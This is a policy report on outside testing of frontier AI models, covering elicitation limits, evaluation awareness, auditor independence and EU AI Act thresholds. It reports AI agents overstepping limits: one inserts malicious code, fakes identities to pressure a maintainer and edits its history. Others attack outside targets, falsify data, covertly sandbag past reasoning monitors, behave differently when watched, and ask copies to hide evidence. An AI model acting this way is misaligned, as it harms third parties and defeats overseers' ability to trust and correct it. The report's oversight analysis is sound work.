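| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

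Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in about one run in five. This rate does not estimate how often it would do so elsewhere, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents reused. AISI's mistakes also contributed. It had made some tasks seem impossible to solve within the rules, and it had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. It also did not monitor the runs live. The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

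Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since AISI sells no models and its report exposed its own errors. The records also showed regulators what some agents were prepared to do while attempting the challenge. A capability score would have missed this, because it would have recorded only whether each agent succeeded. Later tests suggest the problem persisted. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra also attempted attacks on open-source maintainers during testing, although OpenAI described the model as respecting the boundaries of its tasks.

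Developers' own tests can cause such incidents too. OpenAI's staff were running a benchmark when their agents attacked Hugging Face. The danger comes from giving a capable agent a hard task, weak containment and a route to the outside world. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. Tighter controls should reduce the danger, though they may make a test less like a real attack. A law that required much more testing without setting standards for containment could cause more accidents.

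### Selected cases and a missing comparison

Published cases are a poor guide to how often external testing finds something important. Companies often decide whether outsiders may test a model and can remove confidential details from the results. Testers may also be more likely to write up a striking discovery than a test that found nothing important. A regulator who reads about five important findings can't tell whether they came from ten tests or two hundred. Published cases can also make important findings look rarer than they are, because the most sensitive ones may stay secret.

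No published study compares similar models with and without external testing. Comparing developers as they are today would be misleading. Companies that invite testers may already be more careful than the rest, which would make testing look more effective than it is. Testers also concentrate on the most capable models, which would make testing seem linked to danger. Even a fair comparison would take years to show a clear difference, because there are so few leading developers and serious incidents are so rare.

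The known discoveries don't show how much difference external testing made. METR found real weaknesses at Anthropic, for example, but nobody knows whether the company's own staff would have found them a week later or only after an agent had exploited them.

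## Could a model be more dangerous than its tests show?

A model could be more dangerous than its tests show, for two main reasons. Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, and the model may behave better when it detects a test than in ordinary use. Both problems affect benchmarks and external tests. Testers with plenty of time and deep access to a developer's systems can do the most about them, but even they can't be sure they have solved either one.

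### Why a score is a lower limit

A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may have the ability but have run out of time or needed a tool that the testers didn't provide. Testers can raise that limit through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time, which is called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes how the testers elicited that capability.

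McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at AISI, measured how much computing time affects test results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models much larger token budgets than usual (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and let them keep submitting new answers. The table shows the average gain for six models when the researchers raised the budget from the top of the usual range to the study's limit.

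| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
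| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, testing with the usual budget missed a lot of ability on two of the benchmarks and almost none on the other three, and nobody could have known which two without running the larger tests.

Hacking skill, which matters more to a regulator than mathematics, was still improving at the largest budgets. To decide whether a score had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget and converted the gain into points per tenfold increase:

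growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If a score rose from 40% to 43% over that last doubling, the growth would be 3 ÷ 0.30, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. The researchers treated growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as levelling off. All ten models they examined on 71 short hacking challenges exceeded that threshold at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models examined on AISI's 32-step attack on a weakly defended network exceeded it at 100 million tokens.

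Extra attempts helped on every benchmark where the researchers measured them. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer again raised its success rate to 1.4 times the first-attempt rate, or to twice that rate if the model was told whether each answer was right. An attacker breaking into a computer can see whether each attempt worked. Someone following biology advice may not be able to tell which answer is right, and would then benefit less than the measured gains, because the researchers counted a success if any of the model's answers was right.

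McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually made better use of large budgets, which let them solve harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than it did for the last.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The company treats a score of 80%, the consensus score of experts, as a warning level. Astra scored 63.3% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right. The 90% is an upper limit, since the model might have got some of the questions it refused wrong. In some of its more advanced biology tests, OpenAI avoided this uncertainty by using a version without refusal training.

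### Which testers can draw out more?

People who run a fixed benchmark can easily reduce the gap by publishing scores at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. A regulator could then see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. But a fair comparison requires giving every model the same tools and rules, and some models would do better with other tools. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit because they kept their methods simple and uniform.

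Outside testers can adapt their tools to each model, but they may not have time to do so in a short test. AISI could not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks, and it reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo Research had three days with the model.

A longer test with full access gives evaluators time to find out why a model failed, improve its tools and try again. With the employee-like access that Charnock and colleagues recommend, they can also start from the company's own best methods. They will still have to stop testing at some point, and an attacker might think of a method they didn't.

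So a regulator needs a standard for how much effort is enough. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* would have testers allow for the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers gave this 75% and asked the company to specify those resources. The detail matters because a test with a budget of a few hundred dollars may fairly measure what an amateur could do with a model but is a poor guide to what a government could do.

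### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

In 2024, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3 Opus had flagged an odd sentence in a test as possibly inserted to check its attention. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests.

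The measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools to do tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and more recent tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The highest score went to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so today's best models may well do better. Small differences between models mean little, because a poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, and the scores also depended on which company's model had produced the real conversations.

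This method shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it thinks about being tested unprompted. Testers therefore also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%.

A model's written remarks don't show all of its reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor but could often still tell, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down than GPT-5.6 Sol can. When AISI gave Astra mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning, it solved half of those that would take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. OpenAI has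 warned that models' reasoning about how people will grade or monitor them may not stay legible as training continues.

Companies can check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. However, cheema points out that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Regulators need that information most, because awareness doesn't distort a test result if the model behaves as it otherwise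 would.

### What awareness does to a safety score

Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it doesn't recognise a test. Suppose also that it recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Testers will then measure

measured rate = *r* × (1 − *a*), so that *r* = measured rate ÷ (1 − *a*)

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's rate could be higher when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Across Apollo's tests, it voiced such awareness in 41.1% of runs. If it recognised this test equally often and falsified data only when unaware, its rate when unaware would be 0.17 ÷ 0.589, or about 0.29%, which is still very low. If it instead recognised the test in 99% of runs, often without saying so, that rate would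 be 17%.

Voiced awareness alone is therefore unlikely to hide a serious problem here, but unvoiced awareness could. Apollo concluded that, given the awareness it saw and the short time it had, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In January, as Igor Ivanov noted, Apollo had also cited evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

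Awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour to some degree, though it is extreme to assume that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signals linked to this awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

### Tests that resemble real use

One remedy is to make tests hard to tell from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra redo that step in a simulated workspace. An AI judge that saw the original and the simulation side by side picked the simulation as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

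Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records and a far higher share in Apollo's tests. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than a low score on a test that the model had openly recognised. But it covers only the last step of ordinary coding work, so it provides little evidence of how Astra would behave when offered a rare chance to do something much worse.

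Evaluation awareness affects fixed benchmarks the most. When Li and colleagues showed three leading models transcripts from well-known benchmarks, the models labelled them as tests more than 83% of the time on average. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because they still won't look like customers' requests. Outside testers can build more realistic scenarios, but those who work through an online interface have no records of real use to base them on. Embedded evaluators could use the company's records and check how a model's behaviour changed during training.

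Data from real use after release avoids the problem of artificial tests. Vanschoren recommends continuous monitoring partly because fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms. But a model may also behave differently when it knows it is being monitored. In one OpenAI experiment, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning after it received a message saying that a monitor would read that reasoning.

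### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes did this in test scenarios to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Apollo also found that the goals in a model's instructions strongly influenced such deception, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would underperform in an ordinary test.

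OpenAI told two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge to find out whether testers would notice. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which could be enough to bring a model under a risk threshold. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which could also see the models' actions, caught almost none from either model.

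OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra underperformed covertly when instructed to, but OpenAI saw no such concealment when it only told the model that a monitor was present. The experiment therefore measures what Astra can do and gives little reason to think that its actual scores were too low. Still, a regulator shouldn't take the absence of suspicious reasoning as proof that a model tried its best.

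### What good and bad results are worth

All this makes a result that reveals danger more informative than one that doesn't. Suppose that a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not. A weak test would expose a dangerous model 40% of the time, because the testers may not try hard enough or the model may recognise the test. A strong test would expose it 95% of the time. Either test wrongly flags a safe model 2% of the time. After a bad result on the weak test, the chance that the model is dangerous is

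0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.02) ≈ 95%

The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Test | Chance of danger after a bad result | Chance of danger after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (exposes 40% of dangerous models) | 95% | 38% |
| Strong (exposes 95%) | 98% | 5% |

A regulator can act on a test result that shows a model is dangerous even if the test was short or clumsy, because the quality of the test barely changes what such a result means. Quality matters much more when a test finds no danger.

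Two tests of Astra show that a good result in one test may not rule out bad behavior in another. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack something outside its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI then put Astra into a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the rate fell to 2 in 500.

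Bad results can also mislead. Astra often considered that AISI's scenario might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes a scenario is simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI is studying this further, but notes that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their limits. Such incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

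A regulator needs two further kinds of evidence before relying on a good result. To show that the test was hard enough, testers can report their budget and tools, how they handled refusals, whether the score had stopped rising, and which attackers their effort was meant to match. To show that the model didn't recognise the test, they can report how often it said it was being tested, whether its internal activity showed signs of awareness, and whether the result held in runs with no sign of awareness. Benchmark makers can supply most of the first kind of evidence, but much of the second requires the developer's help because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internal activity through an ordinary interface.

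Better scores may be a reason for more scrutiny. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported that its models had tried to get other copies of themselves to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

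## What makes an outside tester independent and competent?

An outside tester is independent if the company it tests can't reward it for a favourable report or punish it for a harsh one. It is competent if its staff have the skill, time and equipment to find a serious problem. Testers of AI models have difficulty with both, because they are few and rely on the companies for access.

### How a company can influence its testers

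A company that chooses its own tester can avoid the strict ones. Take an invented case in which each of five testers would catch a certain flaw 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a regulator picked one of them by lot, the flawed model would have a 20% chance of a clean report. If the company could quietly try all five and publish the best result, that chance would be

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

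Payment is a second source of influence, because a tester who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose fees came equally from five leading AI developers would get 20% from each.

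Testers who take no payment can still depend on a company, because it can refuse to let them test its next model. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes Rebbecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, as saying evaluators had told her they "have to be careful" for this reason. The pressure varies between testers. Someone at Redwood Research wrote in a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that the organisation's existence would not be threatened if it lost its official relationships with developers.

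A company can also weaken outside testing by controlling what testers see and publish. Testers can't report a problem in a system they never saw, and a company with the right to edit their report can remove the evidence that makes a conclusion convincing.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The best experiment on these conflicts studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Every year, each heavily polluting plant there had to hire a private auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported the results to the state regulator.

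The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

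The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
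- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the rechecks earned more.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some plants that had stayed in the old system. For particulates (fine dust and soot), the ordinary auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the engineers measured 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

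| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False passes fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

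Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the effect of random assignment or central payment alone is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

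### How far the trial carries over to AI

The trial shows that the same auditor may report differently when someone other than the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and that certification and rotation can fail if nobody checks the work. Both lessons probably apply to AI. But the trial gives no reason to think that AI testers invent results, and many of them are non-profits with less to gain from a fee.

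The rechecks are much harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre and a standard way to measure them, so a second team could show that the first was wrong. There is no agreed limit on how much help an AI model may give with a biological weapon, and no instrument to measure that help. Two honest teams may disagree because one had more computing time or thought of a better attack. A bonus for agreeing with a second team could do harm by encouraging both teams to use the same familiar methods and miss the same danger.

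A second team can repeat some of an outside tester's work, such as running a benchmark on the same version of a model or checking that a filter is running as the company described. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access, and tracking how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's water or electricity, and in the year before the trial it had done so at least once to about one plant in ten. Honest reports put the dirtiest plants at risk of this penalty. Such reports may have less effect where a regulator has no comparable penalty.

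### Six remedies

**Payment from a common fund** would mean that a tester's income no longer depended on satisfying the company. A regulator could collect a levy from developers, or insurers could pay, since insurers lose money if a tester understates a risk. Brundage and colleagues consider both options promising but recommend neither yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers may care less about a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover. The Gujarat prices suggest that the fee should be high enough to cover proper work, whoever pays it.

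Random assignment stops a company from choosing a lenient tester and protects unpaid testers from losing access after a harsh report. But AI testers specialise, whereas Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms that did much the same job. Sending experts on deception to judge a biological risk would waste the test. A regulator could instead draw from a short list of qualified teams for each subject. For long embedded assessments, it could appoint a team for a fixed term and bar the company from dismissing the team during that term.

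**Licensing** sets a minimum level of skill for testers and lets a regulator punish bad work by revoking a licence. California's new laws on standards and registration are a step towards licensing, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would provide for it. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with specialities such as biosecurity. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that would inspect audits and could revoke licences, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Such inspections are needed because certification alone did not make Gujarat's auditors reliable.

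**Limits on other business** prevent a company from rewarding its tester with a consulting contract. Rules can also bar testers from owning the company's shares and require a waiting period when people move between the company and the tester. Strict rules would exclude many of the best-qualified people, because AI experts often hold shares from earlier jobs and can't easily sell them while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

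**Publication rights** determine whether the public learns of a bad result. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some power to redact, as described earlier. Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, a company could correct factual errors at set points and have its objections recorded. The full report would go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair. Auditors would count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

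**Legal protection** matters because most testers are far poorer than the companies they test. A company whose share price fell after a critical report might sue, and testers who fear this could turn down the riskiest models. Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop said outside evaluators need legal protection, according to Princeton CITP. Brundage and colleagues want the "safe harbors" described earlier to be narrow, because blanket immunity could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when an audited model causes harm.

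### Standards for testers

Testers have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that eight organisations including METR, Transluce and SecureBio founded in December 2025, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In September 2026 it added an open letter on evaluators who work inside companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes these requirements:

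- AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.
- The evaluator has full editorial control, and discloses and reduces conflicts of interest.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

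The redaction powers at Anthropic and OpenAI fit awkwardly with full editorial control, even though both companies leave the conclusions to the evaluators.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard leaves large gaps. According to the paper, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and their donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. A regulator could close most of these gaps with stricter disclosure rules, but preventing that pressure would require a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

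Independent testers may still look at the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists eight factors as necessary for outside assessment to work. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

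Two independent and skilled teams may deserve different amounts of trust if one had three weeks and the other three years. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed are meant to show this difference. They describe how sure the auditors are, not how safe the company is, so auditors working at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost estimates for the levels are very rough.

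| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, and some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, internal records, and staff from several departments | Secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
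| 3 (high) | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Higher levels require more independence. At level 1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. Level 2 also requires them to wait between jobs and have a range of clients. From level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Level 4 would probably need a government to be involved, and might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

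Higher levels also cover more of the company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The embedded assessments that began in late 2026 seem to have some features of level 2, such as months of work and access to staff.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for assessments. That is a reason to be careful with their case for more auditing, but it doesn't make the levels less useful for comparing audits.

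### Are there enough testers?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of leading AI models in December 2025. Most were at a handful of non-profits and government institutes.

| Organisation | Staff | Yearly funding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million |
| METR | About 21 to 50 | n/a |
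| Apollo Research | About 15 to 20 | n/a |
| CAISI (US government) | Substantially fewer resources than the UK institute | n/a |

These organisations may have grown since, but at their earlier sizes, the six METR employees at Anthropic would be 12% to 29% of METR's staff, and the six people from Apollo at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of Apollo's. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Giving each of them six embedded evaluators would take 72 people, or more if each company had several teams, as the AI Evaluator Forum wants.

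Money seems to be less of an obstacle. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of those twelve companies would cost $12 million, a fraction of the UK institute's yearly budget. Training people takes longer. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting university researchers, who have many of the right skills and fewer ties to the industry. They expect testers could audit most leading developers at the lower levels fairly soon, but not at the highest.

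Testers publish little about their computing power or how many of their staff hold security clearances, though both affect what they can do. Models' hacking scores were still rising at the largest budgets that McFadyen and colleagues tried, so a tester with little computing time will tend to underestimate a model. If the developer supplies that time for free, as happens with METR, the tester becomes more dependent on the developer. Clearances matter for tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons, and auditors might need them at level 4.

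A law that immediately required many more tests could lower their quality. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described checks on AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Frontier Model Forum adds that the lack of technical standards makes different testers' results hard to compare. To help address these problems, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

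### Government testers or private ones?

Government testers have the clearest advantage in secret matters because they have classified knowledge. A developer may also find it easier to trust them with a dangerous model than to trust a small non-profit, and they don't need the developer's fees.

Hiring is harder for government testers. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can attract and keep enough specialists or move as fast as the industry. Britain's institute is a partial exception. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than private employers. But it still relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so it faces some of the same pressure as a private tester.

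Political pressure could make a government tester too lenient or too harsh. Ministers may want to make a national champion look safe, make a foreign rival look dangerous or punish a company that has annoyed them. In its statement on the international network, CAISI, which is part of NIST, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science (NIST, 2026). This doesn't show that CAISI has distorted any result, but a foreign government would have reason to want a second opinion.

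Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations do most of the auditing while governments set the standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. This would spread power over AI among institutions with different weaknesses. But for weapons and other classified subjects, government testers would have to do much of the work or share what they know with outsiders who have security clearance.

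### The case for relying on a company's own staff

Developers' strongest objection to outside testing is that their own teams know the systems best. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, accepts that outsiders can bring independence and special expertise, but says their work can't replace internal testing. An outsider may spend weeks learning what an engineer already knows, or mistake a quirk of the test software for a dangerous ability. Fully replicating a company's tests also takes a lot of time and computing power.

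This is a good argument for keeping internal testing, which few advocates of outside testing want to abolish, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. Anthropic's staff knew their monitoring well, but a METR employee still found gaps in it that they had missed. Knowledge also doesn't help much if commercial pressure keeps people from acting on it. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Outsiders can use the staff's knowledge by starting from the company's documents, interviewing its engineers and repeating a sample of its tests.

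Developers also worry that each additional person with deep access could leak trade secrets, steal a model's weights or carry one company's ideas to another. Brundage and colleagues take this concern seriously, though they note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. They recommend lending evaluators monitored computers, having them work on the company's premises and dividing sensitive material between people so nobody sees all of it. Businesses use similar arrangements when they inspect each other's confidential records before a merger.

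Testers need different levels of access for different questions, so a company can reserve the deepest access for the few who must examine a model's internal activity. For these testers, researchers are developing protected computing environments that prevent the tester from copying the model and the company from seeing the test. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Until these environments work at full scale, testers who need the deepest access will mostly have to use the company's own machines, where its staff may be able to watch what they test.

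## How do regulators use benchmark results?

Regulators can use benchmark results to decide which models a law covers, to set a pass mark for products, or to choose which models get closer testing. The effect of a wrong result depends on the use. If a model is wrongly left outside a law, none of the law's duties apply to it. If a product wrongly passes, it goes on sale with an official score supporting it. If a model is wrongly passed over for closer testing, it misses only that test, but the test may have been the best chance of finding the danger.

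### Which models the EU's strictest rules cover

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, which in some cases include using outside evaluators. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, lists two ways a model can fall into this category. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge using technical tools, including benchmarks. The second is for the European Commission to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel.

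Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the list begins with the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data and the computing used to train it. Vanschoren notes that it also includes benchmarks and evaluations. The Commission can also consider how many people and businesses use the model, and the AI Act Service Desk advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model with ordinary test scores could therefore fall under the strict rules because it runs for hours without supervision.

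For most purposes, though, the act uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb gives the amount:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

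This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Pinsent Masons points out that developers are expected under the act to know in advance when they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. Benchmarks can be run only once there is a model to test. Underperforming on a test also can't lower a model's computing total.

But computing power is a crude guide to danger. If the developer in the example found better data or a better training method and needed only half as many tokens, the total would fall to 6 × 10^24, and the presumption would no longer apply to an equally capable model. Meanwhile, as hardware gets cheaper, more and more unremarkable models cross the threshold. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the act's preamble, calls computing one of several relevant approximations. It adds that the threshold should change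 over time and that regulators should supplement it with benchmarks that strongly predict both capability and systemic risk. The most popular benchmarks cover little of the relevant dangers, so this is a demanding standard.

Benchmarks already matter to a company that wants to keep its model out of the systemic-risk category. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a developer over the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't amount to a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Companies normally want high scores, but here a low score could save a company a great deal of work, so a regulator would have to check that the company had really tried to draw out the model's abilities.

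### A proposal to use capability and safety scores together

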